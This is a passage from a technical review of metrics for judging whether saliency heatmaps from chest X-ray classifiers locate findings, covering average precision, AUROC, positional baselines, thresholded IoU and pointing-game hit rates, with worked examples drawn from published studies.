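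Both scores are also unaffected by how much hotter one pixel is than another. If the heats in the example were 100, 2 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1, a viewer would see one bright spot on a nearly dark film. If they were 1.02, 1.01 and 1, the viewer would see a broad, even blob covering a quarter of the film. Average precision and AUROC would be the same for all three maps. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014), a paper on predicting where people look in photographs, illustrates this for AUROC with two maps that have the same pattern but different strengths.

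Average precision and ROC area depend only on how a saliency map ranks the pixels, which makes them convenient for comparing methods with unrelated scales, such as Grad-CAM and LIME. They are less useful for judging what a clinician will see, because the colours on the screen also depend on the size of the differences between pixel values.

### Eight methods against an average mask

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) carried out the main study to use pixel average precision on chest films, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They trained one classifier for pneumothorax on the SIIM-ACR images and another for pneumonia on the RSNA images. Both classified well, with test AUROCs of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.936 for pneumonia. The test films included 246 with pneumothorax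 and 601 with pneumonia.

The team then made heatmaps with eight methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, smoothed versions of both (averaged over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, a combination of those two, and XRAI. XRAI starts from Integrated Gradients, divides the image into small regions and merges the regions with the most heat.

They compared the heatmaps with a high baseline and a low one. The high baseline was a network trained on the radiologists' annotations. For pneumothorax they used a U-Net, which labels every pixel, and for pneumonia a RetinaNet, which draws boxes. To turn the boxes into a heatmap, they gave each pixel the probability of the highest-scoring box that covered it. For the low baseline, they averaged all the masks in the training and validation sets and used the resulting image for every patient.

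| Map | Pneumothorax, average precision | Pneumothorax, AUROC | Pneumonia, average precision | Pneumonia, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, lowest of the eight | 0.024 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.608 |
| Average training mask | 0.142 | 0.730 | 0.465 | 0.886 |
| XRAI, highest of the eight | 0.224 | 0.800 | 0.519 | 0.890 |
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.404 | 0.874 | 0.596 | 0.947 |

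The average mask, which ignores the patient's own X-ray, did as well as most of the saliency methods or better. For pneumothorax, only XRAI had a significantly higher average precision than the average mask. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and their combination did not differ significantly from it, and the other four methods were significantly worse. For pneumonia, the average mask scored higher than every method except XRAI. Even XRAI, the best-scoring method, is a doubtful guide to the classifier, because its maps changed too little when the team randomised the classifier's weights.

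The AUROC columns make the maps look better than average precision does. For smoothed Integrated Gradients on pneumothorax, the same maps have an AUROC of 0.640, which seems mediocre, and an average precision of 0.024, which seems close to useless.

XRAI's higher score for pneumonia (0.519) than for pneumothorax (0.224) does not show that heatmaps locate pneumonia better. The pneumonia marks are boxes, which cover more area and have simpler shapes than outlines of trapped air, and Arun and colleagues note that this makes the task easier. The average mask, which is the same for every image, improved even more, from 0.142 to 0.465. XRAI's lead over it was larger for pneumothorax.

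The scores also varied widely around their means. XRAI's standard deviation for pneumothorax was 0.240, more than its mean of 0.224. Since the score can't go below zero, this suggests that XRAI scored near zero on many films and high on some.

The comparison with the average mask is uneven, however, because the mask draws on thousands of radiologists' marks, while the classifiers had no location labels. A heatmap could score lower than the mask and still contain information the mask lacks, such as which lung is affected. But a score of 0.46 for pneumonia boxes is possible without any information about the patient, so a respectable score doesn't show, as is usually assumed, that the method found this patient's pneumonia.

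A localisation score needs a location baseline beside it, ideally one for each finding. The baseline takes almost no computation, and it matters most for findings that are always in the same place, such as those involving the heart.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) used a different baseline. Qiu drew a box around the largest hot region of each heatmap and compared it with three copies of the same size, one shifted, one placed at random and one fixed at the centre of the image. The original box had to beat whichever copy did best for that finding. When the boxes came from class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, one of these copies met a lenient criterion, an overlap of at least 0.1, on every case of cardiomegaly in ChestX-ray14, so Qiu set cardiomegaly aside as uninformative.

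Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM beat their moved copies on two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and on how Qiu measured overlap. On CheXlocalize, they did so on two or three of eight to ten findings. The test can be passed, since the benchmark's three radiologists beat moved copies of their own boxes on four to seven of seven or eight findings.

A low score can also hide real skill. Grad-CAM succeeded on only 13% of nodules, but its outcomes for the real box and the moved copy differed 7 to 10 times in each of three training runs, and each time it succeeded on the real box. Qiu knew of no earlier chest X-ray study with a positional control, though the 2020 average mask is effectively one.

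### Shifting the mask

Qin and colleagues build a location correction into the score itself. They begin with the contrast heat, which is the mean heat inside the mask minus the mean heat outside. In the 400-cell example that is 2.00 − 0.29 = 1.71. Then they shift the mask to random positions, keeping its shape and area, recompute the contrast each time, and report how far the real value stands above the shifted ones:

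$$\mathrm{CH\text{-}}z = \frac{\mathrm{CH} - \mu_{\text{shift}}}{\sigma_{\text{shift}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{shift}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{shift}}$ are the mean and standard deviation over the shifts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score averages heat instead of ranking it, so it again depends on the size of the differences. Qin and colleagues treat 2.0 as a rough reference level for a good result.

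A weakness of this correction is that it can move masks outside the chest. It "rolls" the mask, which normally means that whatever leaves one edge of the image reappears at the opposite edge, so many of the shifted masks will lie partly or wholly over the neck, the arms or the empty film. Real findings are almost never there. Chapagai and colleagues drew a thoracic region on each radiograph and found that it contained on average 99.0% of the pixels in the CheXlocalize outlines, 98.0% of those in the VinDr-CXR boxes and 96.3% of those in the NIH boxes. A map that only highlights the chest will therefore score higher against the real mask than against many of the shifted ones, even if it contains no information about the finding.

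We can use a 20 × 20 grid to work out how much this matters. The chest is a 14 × 14 square in the middle, covering 49% of the image, with uniform heat inside it and none outside. We count every possible shift once, with wrapping.

| Map | Finding | CH-z |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform heat over the chest | 4 × 4 cells, anywhere in the chest | 1.3 |
| Uniform heat over the chest | 8 × 8 cells, about the size of an enlarged heart | 1.7 |
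| Fixed 8 × 8 patch where the heart usually is | 8 × 8 cells, one cell away from the patch in each direction | 2.8 |
| Heat exactly on the finding | 8 × 8 cells | 3.9 |
| Heat exactly on the finding | 4 × 4 cells | 7.3 |

The uniform chest map scores more than half the reference level for a small finding and most of it for a large one. A map that highlights the same place on every film easily exceeds the reference level when the finding is an enlarged heart. The maximum score also depends on the finding's size, so a CH-z of 2.8 is about 70% of the maximum for the heart-sized finding but less than 40% for the small one. A z-score above 2, read as a significance test, would reject only the implausible hypothesis that the finding could have been anywhere on the film.

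Real heatmaps do favour the chest. Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of heat inside the thoracic region by the share of the image that the region covers, so evenly spread heat gives 1. For their DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, and fewer than 3% of the maps fell below 1. Those medians include maps for false positives as well as true positives. A Grad-CAM map for a finding the patient doesn't have would probably still do fairly well against masks shifted off the chest.

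An easy fix is to allow only shifts that keep the mask within the chest. The uniform chest map then has the same contrast at every position and scores zero. The fixed patch over the heart would still have an advantage, because most positions in the chest are away from the heart. Removing that advantage requires comparison masks from the same finding in other patients, aligned to this patient's chest.

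### Shuffled metrics for radiologists' gaze

Eye-movement researchers have long had a version of this problem. People tend to look at the middle of a photograph, so a blob in the centre predicts their gaze well whatever the picture contains. *A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric* (2017) shows that such a blob scores higher on several standard metrics than a map computed from the image. Shuffled metrics correct for this by comparing gaze on one image with gaze on others. Shuffled AUROC takes its negative points from places where people looked in other images, instead of from anywhere in this one. A map of the usual gaze pattern then scores at chance, as *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains.

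Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, applied these metrics to chest X-rays. They used the 91 REFLACX radiographs that all five radiologists had read with an eye tracker, and compared each saliency map with the average gaze of four readers. They scored the fifth reader's gaze in the same way to represent agreement between people. They also scored a deliberately crude baseline, a filled outline around the lungs and the space between them.

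The plain correlation with the group's gaze was 0.637 for the lung outline and 0.632 for the fifth radiologist's gaze. Because an outline with no information about disease matched the group as well as a radiologist did, the score could not show whether a heatmap was any good.

For the shuffled version, the team subtracted each map's correlation with a centre-bias map, the average gaze pattern fitted to each patient's chest:

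$$\mathrm{sNCC} = \mathrm{corr}(\text{gaze}, \text{map}) - \mathrm{corr}(\text{centre bias}, \text{map})$$

On the shuffled score, the lung outline fell to −0.187 and the fifth radiologist to 0.028. The heatmaps also changed order. Grad-CAM on an ordinary network had the highest plain correlation of any heatmap, 0.437, but its shuffled score was −0.067. Grad-CAM on a network with attention gates, extra layers that learn to weight some parts of the image more than others, had a lower plain correlation, 0.343, but a higher shuffled score, 0.029.

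Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that a heatmap can resemble radiologists' gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does. The scores of 0.029 and 0.028 support this, but both are barely above zero on a scale from −2 to 2. Once the usual gaze pattern is removed, the radiologists agree very little with one another, so a heatmap can match them with a score near zero. On shuffled AUROC, where chance is 0.5, the same heatmap scored lower than the fifth radiologist (0.529 against 0.558).

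The subtraction can also overcorrect. The two scores for the lung outline imply that it correlates at about 0.82 with the centre-bias map, against 0.64 with the gaze on a particular film. Some of that difference probably arises because the centre-bias map averages many readings rather than four, which makes it smoother and so a better match for a smooth outline. A smooth heatmap could lose points in the same way.

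Shuffling is just as easy to apply to findings, by taking the negative pixels for the AUROC from other patients' masks of the same finding. This removes the average training mask's advantage, but it also lowers the score of a correct map when the finding's position varies little between patients. If 85% of the pixels drawn from other patients' heart masks also fall inside this patient's heart, a flawless map of the heart gives those pixels the same value as the positives and ranks only the other 15% lower, for a shuffled AUROC of 0.575. For a pneumothorax, where the overlap might be 10%, a flawless map would score 0.95.

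## Thresholded heatmaps and intersection over union

Unlike average precision, IoU requires a threshold. Researchers keep the heatmap pixels at or above it and compare the resulting region with the reference mask. Changing the threshold can affect the score more than changing the saliency method.

### Where to cut

The simplest rule is to rescale each map so that its coldest pixel is 0 and its hottest is 1, then keep every pixel above a fixed cut, such as 0.5. For the first ChestX-ray8 results, Wang and colleagues scaled heat from 0 to 255 and applied cuts at 60 and 180 separately. In the 400-cell example, the cut at 60 would keep all 100 warm cells, and the cut at 180 would keep only the four hottest.

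A cut at a fixed fraction of the maximum depends heavily on the hottest pixel. If one of the four hottest cells in the example had a heat of 9 instead of 3, a cut at half the maximum would keep one cell instead of 40, and IoU would drop from 0.27 to 0.06. Average precision would stay at 0.44.

Otsu's method takes the cut from the map's own distribution of heat. Each possible cut splits the pixels into a cold group, with share $w_0$ and mean heat $\mu_0$, and a hot group, with share $w_1$ and mean heat $\mu_1$. The method chooses the cut that maximises

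$$w_0\,w_1\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$$

In the example, this comes to 0.39 for the cut that keeps all 100 warm cells, 0.34 for the one that keeps regions A and B, and 0.07 for the one that keeps A alone. Otsu's method therefore keeps all the warm cells, which gives the lowest IoU of the three. It also finds a region in any map that isn't uniform, even when the classifier gives the finding a probability close to zero. Chapagai and colleagues, who use Otsu's method, count maps that are zero everywhere as misses.

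A third option is to tune the threshold on annotated images. The CheXlocalize team mainly used Otsu's method, but also tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 on their validation images and kept the one with the highest mean IoU for each finding. The choice between the two methods made no significant difference to the team's comparison of heatmaps with radiologists. Tuning requires annotated images that are kept out of the final score, and Qiu points out that ChestX-ray14 has no such set.

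The last rule is a percentile threshold, which keeps a fixed share of the hottest pixels. In *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) kept pixels above the 70th percentile, roughly the top 30%. Barring ties, the region is then the same size on every film, whether the finding is a nodule or an enlarged heart.

| Rule applied to the 400-cell example | Cells kept | Cells inside the finding | IoU |
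|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4 | 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Top 10%, or a fixed cut at half the maximum | 40 | 12 | 12/44 = 0.27 |
| Top 25%, or Otsu's method | 100 | 16 | 16/100 = 0.16 |

The choice of threshold can also change which saliency method scores higher. Nam and Lee (2021), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks in Medical Diagnosis*, compared class activation mapping with two methods that trace the classifier's score back through the layers to individual pixels. They used the ChestX-ray14 boxes and fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. For cardiomegaly at a threshold of 0.1, class activation mapping scored 0.336 and the better pixel-level method scored 0.754. At 0.5, class activation mapping scored 0.635 and the same pixel-level method scored 0.480. Class activation maps spread widely, so a higher threshold removes the excess area. Pixel-level maps have few high-valued pixels,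 so the same threshold removes most of the highlighted region.

Nam and Lee's scores, however, are probably not plain IoUs. Some researchers average the IoU of the finding with the IoU of the background, and the nodule results suggest that Nam and Lee did too. Class activation mapping scored 0.182 on nodules at the loosest cut, where its maps highlight much of the film, but for a nodule covering 0.5% of the image, a plain IoU that high would require a region covering less than 3%. With the background averaged in, an empty region would score about 0.50 on such a nodule, higher than class activation mapping scored at any of the five cuts. The reversal for cardiomegaly still shows that the cut matters, but these numbers cannot safely be compared with IoUs from other papers.

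### Averaging over percentiles

Qin and colleagues average over several percentiles instead of choosing one. Let $M_p$ be the pixels at or above the $p$-th percentile of heat. Their score, IoU-AUC, is the mean IoU over a set of percentiles $\mathcal{P}$, such as 90, 91 and so on up to 99:

$$\text{IoU-AUC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{|M_p \cap G|}{|M_p \cup G|}$$

In the 400-cell example, region B's 36 cells are tied, so the cuts at percentiles 90 to 98 all keep the same 40 cells and give an IoU of 0.27. The cut at the 99th percentile gives 0.25, so the average over the ten cuts is 0.27.

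The name suggests a scale that runs up to 1, but even a perfect map usually falls well short. Suppose the cut keeps a share $q$ of the image and the finding has area share $g$. The overlap can be no larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the union can be no smaller than the larger one, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(q, g)}{\max(q, g)}$$

A map reaches this ceiling at every percentile if every pixel in the finding is hotter than every pixel outside it. From the 90th to the 99th percentile, the share of the image kept falls from 10% to 1%. If a finding covers 15% of the image, even the largest of these regions is smaller than the finding, and the ceilings average $0.055/0.15 = 0.37$. If a finding covers 4%, the ceiling is 0.25 at the top 1%, 1 at the top 4% and 0.40 at the top 10%, and the average is 0.59. The average ceiling is highest, at 0.64, for a finding that covers 6% of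 the image.

The chance level follows from the same two shares. A region placed without regard to the finding overlaps it on about $qg$ of the image, so its expected IoU is about

$$\frac{qg}{q + g - qg}$$

This is 0.03 for the top 10% of pixels and a finding that covers 4%. The table gives averages over percentiles 90 to 99.

| Area share of the finding | Chance level | Ceiling, all pixels counted | Ceiling, non-zero pixels only |
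|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, such as a nodule | 0.004 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 4% | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 15%, such as an enlarged heart | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The first two columns of scores assume that the percentiles cover every pixel in the image and that no two pixels have the same value. The last column assumes that the percentiles cover only the non-zero pixels, which make up a quarter of the image. The "top 10%" is then 2.5% of the image and the "top 1%" is 0.25%. The ceiling for the heart falls from 0.37 to 0.09, and the ceiling for the nodule rises from 0.15 to 0.44. Qin and colleagues describe their percentiles as "typically computed on non-zero pixels". If a paper reports IoU-AUC without stating which pixels the percentiles cover, readers can't know the scale of its scores.

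Ties between pixel values can push a map's score above the ceiling. Suppose a map has one uniform heat value over exactly the 15% of the image that the heart covers, and zero elsewhere. Every percentile from 90 to 99 equals that value, so every cut keeps the whole heart and the IoU-AUC is 1. If the heat varied from pixel to pixel within the same outline, the map would score 0.37. LIME maps can benefit from ties because their superpixels are uniform, but Integrated Gradients maps can't.

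Ties at zero have the opposite effect. In the example, 75% of the cells are zero, so the 70th percentile is also zero. Keeping every cell at or above zero selects the whole image and gives an IoU of 0.04, while keeping only cells above zero gives 0.16. Taking percentiles of the non-zero pixels avoids this, which is presumably why Qin and colleagues do it.

They treat 0.20 as a rough reference level for a good IoU-AUC. If all pixels count and none tie, no map could reach that level for a finding that covers less than 0.7% or more than 27.5% of the image. Their median was 0.270 over 11 cases of cardiomegaly, 0.214 over five pleural effusions and 0.128 over five cases of atelectasis. For a heart covering 15% of the image, the highest possible score is 0.37, so 0.270 would be about three quarters of the maximum. A fixed patch covering 10% of the image, with heat increasing towards its centre,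 would reach that maximum on every film where it fell inside the heart. The cardiomegaly score therefore needs a location baseline at least as much as average precision does.

### Boxes and a second cut-off

The ChestX-ray14 reference marks are boxes, so researchers usually draw a box around the hot region before scoring it. They then often apply a second threshold, this time to the overlap, and report the share of findings that pass. Wang and colleagues set this pattern. Their heatmaps had only 32 × 32 cells for images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and the boxes they drew were often larger than the radiologist's. They therefore reported a second measure beside IoU, the intersection over the area of the detected box:

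$$\mathrm{IoBB} = \frac{|B \cap G|}{|B|}$$

where $B$ is the box drawn from the heatmap. If $B$ completely contains the finding, IoBB and IoU are equal. If $B$ lies completely inside the finding, IoBB is 1 however little of the finding it covers.

| Finding | IoU above 0.1 | IoU above 0.5 | IoBB above 0.1 | IoBB above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 94% | 18% | 99% | 88% |
| Atelectasis | 69% | 5% | 73% | 28% |
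| Pneumothorax | 38% | 3% | 46% | 18% |
| Nodule | 14% | 1% | 16% | 1% |

The same network locates cardiomegaly in 99% or 18% of cases, depending on which column of results is used. Requiring an IoU above 0.1 is very lenient for a heart, because a box around the entire film passes if the heart covers more than a tenth of the film. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, about 70% of the hearts passed on IoBB but failed on IoU, which means the detected box lay mostly on the heart but did not match its extent.

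Wang and colleagues also reported results at IoU cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and *Anatomy-Driven Pathology Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023) calls these the commonly used thresholds for the dataset. That paper averages a detector's precision over all seven. The average combines low cut-offs, which require only roughly the right area, with high ones, which require nearly the right outline. Few heatmaps meet the high cut-offs.

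Qiu examined how the heat threshold interacts with the overlap threshold. The table shows one network's results on all 984 ChestX-ray14 boxes at different fixed thresholds.

| Method and heat cut | Median box area, relative to the radiologist's box | IoU of at least 0.1 | IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping, 0.50 | 5.92 times | 53% | 14% |
| Class activation mapping, 0.70 | 2.09 times | 59% | 7% |
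| Grad-CAM, 0.50 | 2.80 times | 57% | 12% |
| Grad-CAM, 0.60 | 1.78 times | 58% | 7% |

At the conventional heatmap cut of 0.5, the median class activation box could not have an IoU above $1/5.92 = 0.17$, even if perfectly placed. Raising the cut improves the success rate on the lenient IoU criterion but roughly halves it on the strict one. The strict successes are probably mostly large findings such as hearts, which a large box fits well but a smaller one no longer covers. No single cut is therefore best for both criteria, and a developer who reports only one IoU threshold can choose the cut that scores best on it.

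When a map has several separate hot regions, researchers can draw the box around the largest region, around the one with the hottest pixel, or around all of them together. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM tend to produce a single blob, so this choice changed their success rates at an IoU of 0.1 by only 2.1 and 1.2 percentage points. Qiu's method multiplies the class activation map by a map of how unusual each patch looks compared with other patients, which leaves several scattered peaks. It located 64% of findings with the largest region, 42% with the hottest and 44% with all of them. It was the best of the three methods under the first rule and the worst under either of the others, and Qiu reports this sensitivity to the rule as the method's main limitation.

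### Seven saliency methods and a human benchmark

The 2022 study that introduced CheXlocalize is the most thorough IoU study of chest X-ray heatmaps. The team tested seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers patches of the image in turn and records how the output changes. They ran the first three on three network architectures (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4) and the other four on DenseNet-121 only. Radiologists outlined ten findings in the test set, which had 668 radiographs from 500 patients.

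For each case, the team averaged the heatmaps of several trained networks, enlarged the result to the size of the radiograph, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and thresholded it with Otsu's method. The ensemble had a higher mean IoU than the best single network on every finding. The published figures are for averaged heatmaps, so a hospital that runs one network should expect lower scores.

The team blurred pixel-level maps before thresholding them, replacing each pixel with the average of a square around it. Integrated Gradients, for example, produces scattered hot pixels, which have a low IoU even when they all lie inside the finding. If they filled only a fifth of it, the IoU would be 0.2. Using validation images, the team chose squares 100 pixels wide for Integrated Gradients on DenseNet-121, 50 for DeepLIFT and 80 for layer-wise relevance propagation. Blurring makes the comparison fairer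 to pixel-level methods, but the resulting IoU measures the blurred map rather than the method's original output.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, so the team compared it with the human benchmark, a second set of outlines by three other radiologists. Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 24.0% lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.2% to 29.6%. It was significantly lower on five of the ten findings. The largest gap was for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM scored higher than the radiologists on atelectasis and consolidation, with more than twice their score on consolidation.

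The 24.0% compares two averages over the ten findings, so findings with high IoUs influence it most. It doesn't show that the saliency maps' scores on individual findings range from less than a quarter of the human score to more than double it. It would also have been different if the team had chosen other findings.

A network can detect a finding accurately even when its heatmap localises it poorly. The network detected support devices, such as catheters and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's mean IoU for them was 0.163. Part of the problem is Grad-CAM's coarse resolution, which the team gives as 14 × 14 cells. A catheter one hundredth as wide as the film fills at most 14% of a column of these cells, so a heatmap that marked only the cells the catheter crosses would still have an IoU of about 0.14.

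Differences in size also limit the human benchmark's IoU. Qiu measured both sets of outlines and found that the benchmark radiologists typically marked 68% of the area that the reference radiologists marked for the same finding. Two regions with that ratio of areas can't have an IoU above 0.68, even if one lies inside the other. On the same dataset, Qiu's Grad-CAM boxes were larger than the reference boxes, with a median of 1.40 times the area, which implies a maximum IoU of about 0.71. So the mismatch in size may lower the radiologists' IoU about as much as it lowers the heatmaps'.

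### Size and shape

A radiologist who inspected the heatmaps for the CheXlocalize team noticed that the hot regions were too large, did not follow anatomical boundaries and often merged separate patches of disease. The team then used regressions to test how the shape of a finding affects Grad-CAM's IoU. They measured shape by fitting the smallest rectangle around each outline. Elongation is the rectangle's long side divided by its short side, and irrectangularity is the share of the rectangle outside the finding. They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, so its coefficient estimates the change in IoU between the feature's lowest and highest values.

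| Feature of the finding | Change in IoU | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Size | +0.566 | 0.526 to 0.606 |
| Elongation | −0.425 | −0.497 to −0.354 |
| Irrectangularity | −0.256 | −0.292 to −0.219 |
| Number of separate patches | −0.115 | −0.220 to −0.010 |

After correcting for multiple tests, the team did not count the last effect as significant. Each regression used one feature at a time, so different coefficients can partly reflect the same effect. For example, if elongated findings also tend to be small, the second row partly repeats the first.

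Some of the large size effect comes from how IoU is calculated. Suppose a heatmap always highlights 10% of the image and always contains the whole finding. Its IoU is 0.10 for a finding that covers 1% of the image and 0.50 for one that covers 5%, although it locates both equally well. Size, elongation and irrectangularity also predicted how far Grad-CAM fell behind the radiologists. The same arithmetic can produce that gap, because radiologists draw smaller outlines around smaller lesions and a coarse heatmap can't shrink to match. The result is a concern for clinicians who want to see a lesion's extent, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier used the wrong part of the image.

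### Which cases count

The CheXlocalize team computed its main results only on cases with both a reference outline and a heatmap region. It generated heatmap regions only for findings the model predicted, so the main results excluded findings the model missed. The team did this to make the comparison fair, since the benchmark radiologists already knew which findings were present and couldn't miss any either.

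Computing IoU only on the cases a classifier flags is a sensible way to study the heatmap on its own, but it can make a classifier that misses many findings appear to localise well. Suppose one classifier flags 60 of 100 effusions, with a mean IoU of 0.40 on those 60, and another flags only the 30 most obvious, with a mean IoU of 0.50. The second scores higher on flagged cases, but if every missed effusion counts as zero, the first scores higher, at 0.24 to 0.15.

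The team also reported results on the full dataset, blanking the heatmap region whenever the predicted probability fell below a level chosen on validation images. Chapagai and colleagues report results for both the full set of annotated findings and the subset that each model flagged. Qin and colleagues scored only findings with a predicted probability of at least 0.7 and a reference ellipse that the radiologist had marked with high certainty. That left 24 cases, which were probably among the easiest.

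*VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset of questions and answers about chest radiographs, is even stricter about which boxes it includes in mean IoU. It counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU with a reference box is at least 0.3, and averages IoU over the correct boxes only, so the mean can't fall below 0.3 however many predicted boxes are incorrect.

The CheXlocalize design is still in use. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, presents a classifier that works patch by patch and uses mean IoU on the same outlines to compare its maps with those from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM.

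### Small lesions that IoU overlooks

IoU is calculated from pixel counts, so a large lesion can outweigh several small ones. White and colleagues object that a map which covers one large target and misses several smaller ones scores too high, even if the smaller ones also matter to the classification. Suppose a patient has a lung mass of 90 cells and five nodules of 2 cells each. A heatmap that covers the mass exactly and misses every nodule has an IoU of 90/100 = 0.90. A heatmap that covers all six lesions and 25 extra cells around them has a lower IoU, 100/125 = 0.80, although a radiologist looking for metastases would prefer it.

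White and colleagues therefore paired IoU with a score for whether the heatmap locates each target. They used both on 95 radiographs in which a hospital doctor had outlined effusions. Their percentile threshold also limits the IoU of small effusions. When it keeps 30% of the image, an effusion covering 3% can't have an IoU above 0.10, so the average depends mostly on the large effusions.

### Vision-language models

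Recent work applies the same scores to vision-language models, which learn from pairs of images and text. A user types the name of a finding, and the model rates how well the radiograph matches it. The heatmap comes from the similarity between the text and each part of the image, or from the model's attention weights, which link words to image patches. In *XBENCH*, Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested seven such models on 36 findings and 12,601 cases from seven datasets, without training them further for the task.

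They searched for the best heatmap threshold between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and do not mention using separate validation images. The table shows the resulting mean IoUs for the best model, CARZero, and for two weak ones: CLIP, which was trained on everyday images, and BiomedCLIP, which was trained on figures from biomedical papers.

| Reference marks | CLIP | BiomedCLIP | CARZero |
|---|---|---|---|
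| RSNA, pneumonia | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.365 |
| SIIM-ACR, pneumothorax | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| CheXlocalize | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.155 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.223 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.280 |

CLIP and BiomedCLIP both score 0.120 for pneumonia and 0.016 for pneumothorax, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A threshold search that starts at zero can keep the whole image, which gives an IoU equal to the finding's share of the image area. Even a model with uninformative heatmaps can therefore always get the average area share, and the two models' scores are probably this floor. If so, CARZero scores three times the floor for pneumonia but only 1.7 times the floor for pneumothorax. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models locate large, well-defined findings reasonably well and do much worse on small or diffuse ones. Their numbers support this, though part of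 the difference in scores between findings comes from the difference in floors.

Luo and colleagues also compared the best threshold with a fixed threshold of 0.5, using the Dice score, $2|M \cap G| / (|M| + |G|)$, which ranks the regions for any one image in the same order as IoU. The best threshold raised Dice by 11.8 percentage points for DeViDe, 5.9 for CARZero and 0.4 for BiomedCLIP. They recommend reporting both scores, and suggest that models with a small gap between them need little tuning before use. BiomedCLIP's small gap doesn't show that it localises well, because tuning the threshold can't help if the model scores best when the whole film is highlighted.

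## Hit rates: whether the strongest point falls on the finding

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the heatmap's hottest pixel lies inside the reference mask. It doesn't measure how well the heatmap matches the extent of the finding.

### The pointing game

The test was first used on everyday photographs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, called it the pointing game, because it asks a network to point at a named kind of object. They told the saliency method which objects were in the photograph, so the classifier's own mistakes didn't count. For each kind of object they computed

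$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and then averaged over the kinds. If a photograph showed three dogs, the hottest pixel could land on any of them. The game needs almost no processing of the heatmap, which they considered fairer to methods whose maps look very different.

Zhang and colleagues also scored a baseline that always pointed at the centre of the photograph. It hit 69.5% of the time on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established saliency method, did slightly worse than this baseline on PASCAL VOC with one of the networks, scoring 68.1%. They therefore reported separate results for harder photographs, in which the target filled less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object was present. On these, the baseline scored 42.6% for PASCAL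 VOC and 19.4% for COCO.

In the 400-cell example, the four hottest cells all lie inside the finding, so the map scores a hit. The same map had an average precision of 0.44 and an IoU of at most 0.27.

### Tolerance margins

Zhang and colleagues widened every target by 15 pixels on each side to make the test fair to class activation maps, which are only seven cells across. On a 224-pixel image, the centres of those cells are 32 pixels apart. Bilinear interpolation can't create a peak between centres, so the hottest pixel is always at one of the 49 centres. A small object between two centres would therefore count as a miss even if the map peaked in the right cell. With the extra 15 pixels on each side, the target for any object at least 2 pixels wide contains a centre.

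The chest X-ray studies below allow no margin when counting hits. On a 320-pixel radiograph, the cell centres of a 10 × 10 Grad-CAM map are 32 pixels apart, so a nodule 16 pixels wide covers a centre in only a quarter of its possible positions ($(16/32)^2 = 0.25$). Even if the map always peaked in the cell nearest the nodule, it would miss three in four such nodules.

A margin fixes this but also makes chance hits more likely, especially on small findings. On a 224-pixel image, adding 15 pixels on every side of a nodule 16 pixels wide raises its share of the image from 0.5% to about 4%, which makes a chance hit eight times as likely. The same margin around a heart covering 15% of the image raises its share to about 27%, which makes a chance hit less than twice as likely.

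Smoothing the maps can also affect hit rates, though this choice is less visible. The CheXlocalize team blurred pixel-level maps before computing IoU but not before computing hit rates, reasoning that noise didn't matter when they took only one pixel. But a noisy map can have its hottest pixel almost anywhere. Zhang and colleagues blurred their pixel-level maps for the pointing game and found that this helped slightly.

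### Counting regions instead of a point

Qin and colleagues use a version for superpixels. They take the $K$ superpixels with the largest positive weights and compute the share of each one's area that lies inside the reference mask $G$. The map scores a hit if any of these shares reaches a chosen level $\tau$:

$$\text{hit} = \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{j \in \text{top } K} \frac{|S_j \cap G|}{|S_j|} \ge \tau\right]$$

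They set $K = 8$ and $\tau = 0.1$, so only one of the eight superpixels needs to overlap the finding, and by only a tenth of its area.

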